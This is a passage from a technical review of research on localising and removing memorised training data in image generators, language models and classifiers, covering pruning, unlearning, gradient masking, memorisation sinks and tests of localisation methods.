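Wanda's agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but these figures overstate its consistency, because a layer counted as perfect agreement if the method selected nothing there for either embedding, and NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers. For both methods, agreement between the two embeddings was about the same as agreement between prompts for different pictures. Comparing NeMo's selections with Wanda's would show little, because the two methods search different kinds of layer.

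Together with the recovered pictures, these tests show that several routes can lead to the same memorised picture, and that a method which follows one route can miss the others. However, they don't rule out a small set of weights that all the routes share. For example, a model might have 100 neurons that can each set off the same 20 neurons, which then produce the picture. A pruning method that searches only the layer with the 100 triggers would select different neurons for different embeddings, and removing some would leave others that still work, but removing the 20 shared neurons would erase the picture.

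Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only the layers that existing pruning methods target, so they cannot rule out a shared set of weights elsewhere. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that disabling neurons in the convolutional layers failed to stop the copying, so the shared set is less likely to be there. The heavy pruning with Wanda also leaves the question open. Removing 10% of the weights in one kind of layer blocked almost every route that a 50-step search could find, so those weights may include a shared part that the model also uses for ordinary pictures.

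### Removing a picture by training the whole model

Since pruning for one input left others that worked, Kowalczuk and colleagues tried to remove the pictures without first locating them. They used a pruned model to generate surrogates, which are pictures with similar content that do not copy the original. They then searched for embeddings that brought back the memorised picture and trained all the weights of the image-generating network to produce surrogates from those embeddings instead. The training minimised

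‖ε − ε_θ(x̃, t, y)‖²

where ε is the noise added to a surrogate, x̃ is the noisy surrogate, t is the stage of generation, y is the embedding that had recovered the memorised picture, and ε_θ is the model's prediction of the noise. The researchers repeated the search as the model changed, and mixed in ordinary training on other pictures to preserve quality.

After five training passes through the memorised pictures, a 50-step search recovered 2% of them, and the model's FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. SISS, an existing method for unlearning individual pictures, left 39% recoverable. The 2% result also weakens the objection that the search had succeeded simply because the memorised pictures were easy to write into an embedding. If that were the reason, the search should have kept recovering them after the training.

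But the model had been trained against this particular search, and a longer one was more successful. A 100-step search from random embeddings recovered 29% of the memorised pictures. Searches of the same length recovered 8% of non-memorised pictures, although those started from the pictures' own prompts. Some information about the memorised pictures may therefore have survived.

Training every weight could erase a memory held in a small part of the network that nobody had identified, so its success does not show that every weight held part of the memory. Kowalczuk and colleagues take the failure of fine-tuning with LoRA adapters as a sign that removal needs changes across the whole model. However, an adapter can change many layers at once and is limited mainly to a few directions in each matrix, so its failure is weak evidence about which layers hold the picture.

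### Memorised text and general language ability

A language model may not need to store every word of a passage it can recite. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that models partly reconstruct such passages using general knowledge of language. They made pairs of models by continuing to train the same saved version of Pythia twice on almost identical data. Only one model in each pair saw new passages, published after the original training data, at regular intervals. The other was the control.

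Models with better general language ability memorised longer stretches of text. They also usually memorised real passages better than the same tokens in random order. After one exposure, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce on average at most about 12 tokens of a real passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. This suggests that memorisation builds on a model's existing language ability.

To find what triggers a memorised passage, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at one token of the prompt, in one layer, with the state from unrelated text. Some tokens in the passage did not depend on the prompt at all. A closing bracket, for example, might depend only on the opening bracket, or an object on its verb. Other tokens depended on different words in the prompt, mostly through states in the middle layers. These results are evidence against the prompt creating a single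 state that encodes the whole passage, because every later token should depend on such a state. The researchers concluded that the model memorises some tokens and fills in the rest as it would in any text.

This test can miss redundant information in the prompt. If either of two words is enough for the model to reproduce a token, replacing only one of them doesn't change the token, so it appears to depend on neither.

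Huang and colleagues also copied internal states from the model that had memorised the passages into the control model, using models with 160 million parameters. They excluded the memorised tokens that the control could already predict, about a quarter of the total. For the remaining tokens, copying states at a single layer could make the control produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never the next four.

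They then measured how much of this effect the control's own MLP layers could produce, given the right input:

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Each p is the share of attempts in which the control gives the right next token. For p_none, the researchers copy the states around an MLP layer but not the layer's input. For p_in, they also copy its input, which the control processes with its own weights, and for p_out they copy its output as well. If these shares were 10%, 40% and 60%, R would be 30/50, or 0.6. The control's layer, which had never trained on the passage, would account for 60% of the improvement from p_none to p_out.

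R was above 0.5 in most MLP layers, and a similar test gave the same result for most attention layers. This supports the view that reciting a passage relies heavily on ordinary language processing. But R was only about 0.3 in MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, and Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store memorised information. The results are therefore consistent with a few lower layers holding much of what is specific to a passage while the rest of the model helps to turn it into text.

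As with the pruned image generators, a changed input could recover text that a model seemed to have forgotten. Stoehr and colleagues had suppressed memorised passages in GPT-Neo 125M by updating 0.1% of its weights. Huang and colleagues retested this method with about 1,000 variants of the prompt for each passage. On average, the longest match with the memorised text rose from 23 tokens to 36 when they moved the start or end of the prompt, and to 34 when they replaced words with similar ones. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the passage, was no more reliable. The same changes raised its average from 19 tokens to 35 and 31, so changing too few weights can't be the only reason the suppression failed.

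These increases partly reflect the design of the test. The researchers compared the result from one original prompt with the best result from many variants, some of which included up to 20 tokens of the text the model was supposed to have forgotten. Even so, across the two methods the share of passages a model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%, which means that much of the text was still stored in the network.

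### Which layers matter in language models

The lower layers stood out to Huang and colleagues and mattered most in the experiments of Stoehr and colleagues. Other researchers have found that memorisation depends on many layers, or mainly on the upper ones.

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained four 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They gave 15% of the examples wrong labels. After training, they replaced groups of neighbouring layers with layers from a model trained on the correct labels. They also reset the layers and retrained them on the correctly labelled examples. Changing up to 12 layers at once let them test whether several late layers store the wrong labels together, which Maini and colleagues could not do by resetting one layer at a time.

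Replacing any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, undoing all of it required replacing seven to ten layers. Early layers mattered more overall. Replacing the first six stopped the mislabelled examples from moving to their wrong class in every task, while replacing the last six did this in only a few tasks. The activations for these examples shifted gradually from the original class to the wrong one, starting in the first layers. In image classifiers, by contrast, Stephenson and colleagues had seen the wrong labels appear abruptly in late layers.

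Part of the difference may come from the tasks. Dankers and Titov found that the better a model generalised on a task, the more its later layers contributed to memorisation. The correlation was between 0.56 and 0.75, depending on how they measured the depth of memorisation. A network that classifies most new images correctly might therefore memorise in later layers than a language model that generalises poorly on its task.

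Localisation methods are another source of disagreement. Dankers and Titov trained models in which only two chosen layers could learn the mislabelled task, then checked whether each method found those layers. Replacing or retraining layers almost always identified them. The layer with the largest gradients was one of the two only slightly more than 60% of the time, which weakens the gradient evidence from Stoehr and colleagues that memorisation occurs in lower layers.

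Dankers and Titov measured the mislabelled examples as a group, so each example might still depend on only one or a few layers, even if many layers are involved in memorising the whole dataset. If each example depended on one layer, and the examples were divided equally among the 12 layers, replacing one layer would undo about 8% of the memorisation, which is compatible with the figure of less than 15%.

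*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) makes the strongest claim that memorisation depends on the upper layers. The researchers bypassed attention in one block at a time (an attention layer and the MLP layer that follows it) by making each token attend only to itself, and left the MLP layer intact. In a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, doing this to blocks in the last quarter of the model greatly reduced verbatim recall but hardly affected scores on standard benchmarks. Bypassing attention in earlier blocks harmed general performance more.

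Menta and colleagues also derived a limit on how much bypassing attention can change a block's output for the last token:

change ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − α) + approximation error

Here ‖W‖ is the strength of the MLP layer, which is treated as approximately linear. M is the greatest distance between the last token's activations and those of any other token, and α is the share of the last token's attention that is already on itself. Later blocks can amplify the change, so bypassing attention early in the model tends to disturb the final output more.

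This suggests another explanation for their result. A small disturbance near the end of the model may be enough to break exact recall, wherever the model stores the passage. If it left each token with an independent 95% chance of being right, the model would complete only about 8% of 50-token passages. Many benchmark questions require just one correct choice, so the same disturbance could have little effect on them. Menta and colleagues did not bypass the MLP layers, so their experiment can't show that attention matters more than those layers do.

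The findings about lower and upper layers may also concern different kinds of text. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, trained small convolutional networks to classify passages by the attention patterns they produced in Pythia. They compared 54 ways of grouping the passages, and the networks learned one with three groups most reliably. In "guess" passages, the prompt largely determines the continuation, as when a sequence repeats. "Recall" passages are the other memorised ones, and the third group contains passages that Pythia had not memorised. On a score that reaches 100% for perfect classification, the hardest of these groups to identify scored 89%, compared with 65% for an earlier scheme with four groups.

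Guess passages stood out by their attention patterns in the lower layers, and recall passages by attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. Dentan and colleagues argue that this reconciles the lower-layer attention head found by Stoehr and colleagues with the upper-layer results of Menta and colleagues. The explanation is plausible, but a classifier shows where attention patterns differ, and those layers may not be necessary for reproducing the passages. Bypassing attention in the lower and upper layers separately, for each group of passages, would be a more direct test. A model might also complete some guess passages without having seen them in training, in which case the layers involved would be weak evidence of where it stores memorised data.

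## The case that training can decide where memorised data is stored

Different studies of trained networks have located memorised data in a few neurons, in the lower layers, in the upper layers and across the whole model. They may disagree because ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping a memory in any particular place. Some researchers therefore reserve part of the network for certain data, arrange the training so that this data mostly changes that part, and delete that part afterwards.

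### Neurons reserved for individual images

After searching for the neurons behind mislabelled images, Maini and colleagues tried to control which neurons those would be. With ordinary dropout, an image passes through a different random set of neurons each time the network sees it. Their method, example-tied dropout, gives each image the same neurons every time:

1. In every layer, a fixed share of the neurons is active for all images.
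2. Each image also has its own selection from the remaining neurons. These are active only when the network trains on that image or on another image whose selection includes them.
3. At test time, the researchers set the activations of this second group to zero.

Every image trains the first group of neurons, so it can learn features that many images share. Memorising a wrong label helps with only one image, and the neurons tied to that image are a stable place to store the label because fewer other images change them.

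Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-9 networks with wrong labels on 10% of the images. The table gives accuracy before and after they removed the second group of neurons. For mislabelled images, accuracy is the share that the network assigns the wrong label used in training.

| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
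| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Most of the remaining wrong labels could be coincidences. After the removal, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 17.3% of new images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes, a network that had never seen the wrong labels would match them 1.9% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.1% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN, close to the figures in the table. The removal was therefore nearly complete on these images, although the test does not cover altered images or further training.

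The CIFAR-10 network also lost 9.1 percentage points of accuracy on correctly labelled training images. Most of the images it now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. On Feldman's theory, forgetting the unusual ones should lower accuracy on new images. That accuracy rose instead, but the researchers had also removed thousands of harmful wrong labels, which may hide a loss from forgetting the useful rare images.

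The size of the shared group affects this balance. When Maini and colleagues raised it from 10% to 60% of the neurons, accuracy on correctly labelled images after the removal rose from 84.2% to 93.0%. Accuracy on mislabelled images also rose, from 2.9% to 4.9%, so the larger shared group held slightly more of the memories. Making the network smaller did not prevent memorisation, since comparable networks with ordinary dropout or with most of their weights missing still gave over 99% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels.

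### Neurons reserved for repeated text

Repeated passages are harder to isolate than wrong labels, because a model can learn useful language from a passage while memorising it. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) adapted example-tied dropout to this problem. In its main small-scale experiment, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer were active for all text. The other 30% formed a pool of "sink" neurons, and each sequence activated 30% of the pool. The sequence's identifier determined which sink neurons were active, so every copy of the same text used the same ones. There were far more sequences than sink neurons, so sequences had to share them.

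The method relies on the fact that what a model learns about one text fades as it trains on others, while general patterns persist because many texts reinforce them. The model has to relearn the text when it returns, and in ordinary training this cycle can leave traces of the memory throughout the network. A sink neuron is inactive for most other texts, so its part of the memory lasts longer. When the text returns, the model already predicts it fairly well, so the loss is small and the shared neurons change only slightly.

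To test this explanation, Ghosal and colleagues showed a model the same sequence every 40 training steps. Late in training, the loss on that sequence rose and fell much less with sink neurons than without them. This fits the idea that the sinks protect the memory between repetitions.

They then trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 stories that each appeared 128 times. An ordinary model reached a loss close to zero on the repeated stories. With its sink neurons removed, their model had about two-thirds the loss on those stories of a model that had not memorised them. Its loss on unseen stories was similar to the ordinary model's and lower than that of a model trained without the repeated stories, so it had evidently learned something general from them and kept it after the removal.

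Larger models gave similar results. Ghosal and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated stories. Removing the sink neurons closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, without making the models worse on new stories. Up to half the gap remained, so the shared neurons probably held some of the memory. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the sinks isolated memories at every size, but smaller models lost more general performance.

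The method works only if copies of the same text reliably activate the same neurons. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by randomly giving some copies of repeated stories a wrong identifier, which activated the wrong neurons. The method still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but isolated the memories much less well at 50%. Copies of a web page often differ by a heading or a few words, so a developer would need to recognise near-duplicates and give them the same identifier. The method also failed when each sequence activated 70% of the pool instead of 30%, probably because too many other texts then changed the same neurons.

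### Choosing which weights the data can change

Sink neurons are inactive for most data. Gradient masking instead makes the whole network available to all data, but blocks training updates from particular data to chosen weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general form of this method. The developer assigns each piece of data a mask, which multiplies the gradients at chosen points as they pass backwards through the network. A mask value of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged and a value of 0 blocks it.

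Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masked the gradients of the weights themselves, in a method called selective gradient masking. A layer with two neurons shows the difference. One neuron is for the retain set and the other for the forget set, and both receive the input 2. The retain neuron multiplies it by 3, and a second weight multiplies the result by 0.5. The forget neuron multiplies the input by 1, and its second weight is 2. The layer adds the two results to give 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 7. Suppose that the loss rises by 1 for each unit that this output rises. The gradients for an example from the forget set are then:

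| Gradient | Ordinary training | Activation gradients masked | Weight gradients masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight into the retain neuron | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight out of the retain neuron | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Weight into the forget neuron | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight out of the forget neuron | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Signal passed back to earlier layers | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

Masking the retain neuron's activation gradient protects the weight leading into it but not the weight leading out, so some of the forget data can still enter the retain part of the network. It also distorts the gradient that earlier layers train on. Masking the weight gradients avoids both problems, because the program calculates every gradient normally and then discards the updates to the retain weights.

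### Removing a topic with gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a language model with 28 million parameters. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed the updates from selected tokens in these stories to the extra neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. A little further training on the retain set repaired some of the damage that the deletion did to the model's general performance.

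They compared this with filtering, which means training only on data not labelled as part of the forget set. When they labelled all the forest stories, the filtered model was the most resistant to relearning from 64 of them. When they labelled only some, gradient routing removed more than filtering, both before and after this relearning test. But it also made the model worse on other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

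Cloud and colleagues attribute the result with partial labels to an effect they call absorption. The labelled stories train the extra neurons to predict text about forests. Those neurons are also active when the model reads an unlabelled forest story, so they already help to predict it, and the rest of the network has less to learn. A related design, which used separate sub-networks for the two kinds of story, worked only with complete labels. Unlabelled forest stories never passed through its forest sub-network, so absorption could not occur.

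In another experiment, they directed the updates for the word "California" to a single number in a model's internal activations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had not directed the updates for those words there. Absorption can therefore extend to related subjects. That helps when labels are incomplete, but could do harm if the related subjects should stay in the model.

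Cloud and colleagues found that the general damage was large in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and 1.94 on ordinary text. The damage was greater on biology than on ordinary text only after the researchers briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and then on two of the biology texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above on ordinary text.

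Shilov and colleagues divided the training data into three groups. Data labelled as forget-set data updated only the forget weights. When the model trained on data labelled as retain-set data, they switched the forget weights off so that it learned to work without them. When it trained on unlabelled data, it used and updated the whole network.

They tested this by removing Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories. To measure how much Spanish leaked into the remaining weights, they found how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on Spanish, and divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens:

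leakage = (equivalent tokens in ordinary training) / (unlabelled tokens from the forget set)

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish has a distinct vocabulary, which probably makes it easier to separate than most topics.

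Biology in Wikipedia is a more realistic test, because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain a lot of biology. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for biology. The table shows how much compute an ordinary model would need to match each model on the retained subjects, as a share of a full ordinary run. The last column shows how many steps of further training on biology and other text brought performance on biology back to the ordinary model's level.

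| Method | General subjects | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | About 95% | 62% | 350 |
| Filtering out biology | 110% | 93% | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 115% | 33% | 350 |

The filtered models score above 100% on general subjects because they trained on more of those articles in place of the ones filtered out. Gradient masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept much more medicine and chemistry than the stricter one. For comparison, the researchers tried RMU, which alters an already trained model to disrupt its internal representations of the forget set. The RMU model relearned biology in only 50 steps.

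This is good evidence that gradient masking can keep most of a topic out of the remaining weights. But knowledge of biology comes from thousands of articles, and the researchers did not test whether the method could remove a single memorised page.

### Do the remaining neurons come to depend on the deleted ones?

Ghosal and colleagues had earlier tried gradient masking on repeated stories and found two problems. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, because its general neurons received no updates from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons also made it worse at predicting new stories, and this damage grew as training went on.

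Ghosal and colleagues attribute the second problem to co-adaptation. Even when updates are blocked, a memorisation neuron still affects the output while the model trains on other text. Suppose the correct output is 1 and a memorisation neuron adds 0.3. The general neurons then learn to supply only 0.7, so deleting the memorisation neuron leaves the output 0.3 too low. They prove that a version of this happens in a simple linear network, even though no update from the memorised example reaches the general weights.

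Selective gradient masking addresses co-adaptation by switching off the forget weights for some of the other data, about 10% of the non-biology text in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. It cannot solve the first problem, because the retain weights still learn nothing from labelled forget data. That is the intended result for a dangerous topic, but sink neurons are a better fit if a developer wants the model to improve its English from a repeated novel and forget only the exact words.

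### Parts that can be taken out

The methods above work while a model is first learning the data, which is no help to a developer who already has a trained model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe a method called REX that moves a topic into new parts of an existing mixture-of-experts model:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the model uses much more for the hazardous topic than for general text, and add copies of them. Weaken the originals.
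2. Continue training. Text on the hazardous topic updates only the new experts, and general text passes only through the original ones. Extra terms in the loss train the router to send each kind of text to the right experts.
3. Delete the new experts, then apply RMU to suppress what remains elsewhere.

They tested REX on three models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. The table gives Qwen3.5's scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

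| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same RMU on the original model | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts put back after RMU | 80.8% | 80.1% |

Putting the experts back restored nearly all the lost biology knowledge, so they were close to sufficient when combined with the rest of the model. The model still scored 62.9% without them, so other parts of it also held some of that knowledge. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from another model, Intern-S2, hardly changed its biology score, which shows that the choice of experts mattered.

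Jin and colleagues further trained the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, leaving out life-science data. Qwen3.5 with only RMU returned to 78.8% on WMDP-Bio. The version with both RMU and the new experts deleted rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost exactly its score before RMU. The same happened with Intern-S2, but Gemma 4 stayed well below its earlier score. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, further training seems to have undone the effect of RMU but not the effect of deleting the experts.

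Jin and colleagues had more success when they put the experts back, trained the full model and then deleted the experts again. Qwen3.5 then scored only 42.8%, presumably because the experts absorbed most of the updates related to biology. But this protects only against training that the developer does before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the deleted experts to put back, so 63.0% is a better guide to what they could recover with similar training.

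Memories can also be stored outside the network's weights. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes MUNKEY, a system that does this for image classifiers. Each training image has an entry in an external memory. The entry contains a token, which is a list of numbers learned during training, and a fixed key that summarises the image. The classifier receives the image together with its token. Training sometimes hides the image or the token so that the classifier does not rely entirely on either.

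A new image has no token of its own, so the system finds the K training images with the most similar keys. It classifies the new image once with each of their tokens and averages the results:

output = Σⱼ wⱼ f(image, tokenⱼ)

Here f is the classifier. The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for more similar keys. To make the model forget a training image, the developer deletes its entry. This needs no further training and no access to the image itself.

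During training, the system also classifies images using tokens borrowed from their neighbours. It doesn't update the borrowed tokens in these steps, because an image could otherwise leave traces in its neighbours' entries that would remain after its own entry was deleted. The network's shared weights still train on every image, even when its token is hidden, so they could memorise some images directly. Laguna and colleagues therefore describe the separation as a tendency the design encourages, not a formal guarantee.

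### What the designs demand

A common objection is that developers must know before training what they will want to remove. This seriously limits gradient masking, where someone has to choose the topic and label at least part of the data. Absorption reduces the number of labels needed, but cannot help with a topic nobody thought of. The other designs need less foresight. REX can start after the original training, MUNKEY gives every image an entry in case someone asks to remove it, and sink neurons require only that developers recognise copies of the same text.

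But example-tied dropout and sink neurons remove memories less selectively. Their tests deleted all the reserved neurons at once, and because examples share these neurons, deleting the ones assigned to one example would probably damage the memories of others. A developer who wanted a model to forget one passage but keep an equally rare one would need finer control.

Reserving capacity also leaves less of the network for other uses, and the amount reserved varies widely between designs. Ghosal and colleagues set aside 30% of the MLP neurons and then did without them, while Shilov and colleagues reserved under 2% of the MLP neurons and one attention head in 32. MUNKEY's memory grows with every training image. Larger models can presumably spare the capacity more easily, which fits the finding that sink neurons harmed them less.

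None of the designs prevents leakage completely. Shilov and colleagues found that leakage fell with model size, but their largest model in that test had only 64 million parameters. Leakage was much larger in REX, which had to move knowledge that ordinary training had already spread through the model. Even a small leak could matter for verbatim memorisation, because one working prompt may be enough to recover a passage. Ghosal and colleagues list resistance to deliberate extraction as future work.

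### Why ordinary networks may store data differently

A developer can confine a memory to chosen neurons, but an ordinary network may not confine it to any. In example-tied dropout, certain neurons hold an image's wrong label only because the method switched them on for that image and off for most others. A different assignment would have put the memory elsewhere, and without any assignment, nothing in the training favours those neurons over the rest. The experiments show that a network can keep memories apart from general abilities with a modest loss in performance, so much of the mixing in ordinary networks is avoidable.

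Ghosal and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to mix memorisation with general ability. They trained ordinary models on the 100 repeated stories, either as they were or with strings of random tokens attached, and used two existing methods to find and remove the neurons behind the memorised text. One method removed the random strings with little damage but struggled to remove the natural stories. With both methods, removing the stories harmed the model's general ability more than removing the random strings did. A random string resembles a mislabelled image, since neither fits the patterns in the rest of the data. Evidence that a few neurons hold wrong labels may therefore have little bearing on natural text.

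Their theoretical explanation is that gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights, and reusing existing features can require smaller weights than building a separate memory. Suppose a passage activates a general feature with strength 0.8 and a feature unique to it with strength 0.6, and the network needs an output of 1. Using only the unique feature takes a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, whose square is 2.78. Using both features, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, gives an output of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the squared weights add up to only 1. The second solution has smaller weights overall, but it changes a weight that other text also uses.

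This example ignores the other training data, and that data limits how far the general weight can move. The proof by Ghosal and colleagues includes other data, but it covers only a two-layer linear network under several assumptions. When a method fails to remove a story cleanly, their experiment doesn't show whether the memory is mixed with general abilities or the method picked the wrong neurons. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by using masked training to build models in which they know where the data is stored.

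## Do localisation methods find the weights that hold the data?

In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which weights hold a memorised passage, so researchers have no known answer to check a localisation method against. They can compare its results with another method's, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. For example, two methods might both rank neurons by the size of their gradients, calculated in slightly different ways. Both would select the neurons where a small change would most affect the output, so they would pick many of the same ones even if the passage were stored elsewhere.

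According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), it is circular to test localisation methods against the results of an attribution method. An attribution method scores each part of a network by how much it contributes to an output. If researchers treat the highest-scoring weights as the true location of the data, they learn only how well other methods agree with the first one.

The solution is to choose where the data will be stored before the model learns it. Dankers and Titov did this with whole layers, and other researchers have done it with neurons and individual weights.

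### Finding a planted sentence

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted sentences in the MLP layers of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Each neuron in such a layer has an activation hᵢ and a list of outgoing weights vᵢ, and the layer's output is the sum

output = Σ hᵢvᵢ

In their injection test, the researchers picked a small random share of the neurons across all layers and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights on one sentence, until the model had memorised it. They did this for 156 sentences, each time with a fresh copy of the model and a new random choice of neurons. The sentences defined things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and the models' training data was older than that.

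A localisation method then had to find the planted neurons. Its score was

recall = (planted neurons that the method picked) / (all planted neurons)

GPT2-XL, for example, has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. Planting a sentence in 0.1% of them uses about 307 neurons. Picking 307 neurons at random would find fewer than one of these on average, while the best method found 47.5%, or about 146.

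Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

- Zero-out removes each neuron on its own and records how much the loss on the sentence rises.
- Activations multiplies the size of each neuron's activation by the length of its list of outgoing weights.
- Integrated gradients raises a layer's activations gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up each neuron's gradients along the way.
- Slimming learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every neuron. It minimises the loss on the sentence plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values, so only neurons that help to recall the sentence keep a high value.
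- Hard Concrete learns a similar mask but pushes each value towards exactly 0 or 1, since a neuron will in the end be either on or off.

The last two came from research on pruning, and they work much like the masks that Csordás and colleagues learned for individual weights.

### Deleting a passage the model already knew

A method that finds planted sentences might still fail on passages the model memorised in ordinary training. For the deletion test, Chang and colleagues collected 505 such passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL. They zeroed the neurons a method picked for one passage, in every layer except the lowest, and measured the model's accuracy on that passage and on the other memorised ones. Accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct earlier tokens.

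They zeroed neurons instead of retraining them because retraining can suppress a memory stored in other weights, while zeroing a few neurons should suppress it only if the memory depends on them.

The table gives the results for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the injection test, the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons. In the deletion test, the researchers removed 0.5% of the neurons in each layer.

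| Method | Planted neurons found when picking 0.1% | Planted neurons found when picking 0.5% | Fall in accuracy on the target passage (points) | Fall in accuracy on other memorised passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5% | 86.7% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 48.3% | 73.9% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.0% | 30.2% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-out | 16.5% | 26.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
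| Activations | 21.6% | 52.5% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every method did far better than chance. Chang and colleagues report that both tests rank the methods in the same order, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, followed by zero-out and integrated gradients, and activations last. The two mask methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming, led in every model tested, but the order of the other three varied. In both Pythia models, for example, when the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons, activations found more of those neurons than integrated gradients did.

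The mask methods probably do better because they score all the neurons together. If two neurons carry the same information, zero-out gives both a score near zero, but a mask has to keep at least one of them. Zero-out is also the slowest method, taking about 8.5 hours for one passage in the largest model, compared with about a minute for Hard Concrete.

A method can have high recall even when most of the neurons it picks are wrong. If it picks 0.5% of the neurons and only 0.1% hold the sentence, at least four out of five picks are wrong. Hard Concrete's recall of 86.7% therefore means only about 17% of the neurons it picked held the sentence. Deleting all of its picks would remove most of the neurons that held the sentence, along with nearly five times as many that didn't.

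### Shared neurons or poor aim?

The deletion test shows that removing those extra neurons also damages recall of other passages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing the neurons Hard Concrete selected cut accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and 14.7 points on the other memorised passages. Removing those selected by integrated gradients cut accuracy less on both the target (32.3 points) and the other passages (4.9 points). No method thoroughly erased a passage without affecting the others.

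Chang and colleagues sorted the GPT2-XL passages by type and found that removing the neurons for one passage often harmed the model's memory of related ones. Removing the neurons for one mailing address, for example, harmed its memory of other addresses. There was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible, and between the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

This may be because the methods picked neurons that belong to other passages, or because the model uses the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could separate them by neuron. The researchers leave the question open, and say it is debatable whether a method should have to separate such closely related passages. Some web pages collect famous quotations from many books, so the model may have learned several of these passages together.

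The injection test cannot settle this, because each copy of the model held only one planted sentence. A more informative test would plant several related sentences in separate neurons of the same model. If a method still confused them, the method would more likely be at fault.

Chang and colleagues also found that removing about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers of GPT2-XL erased much more of the target passage than removing the same number from a single layer. The exception was the first layer they tried, where removals also badly damaged the other memorised passages. This fits evidence from other studies that a memorised passage depends on many layers.

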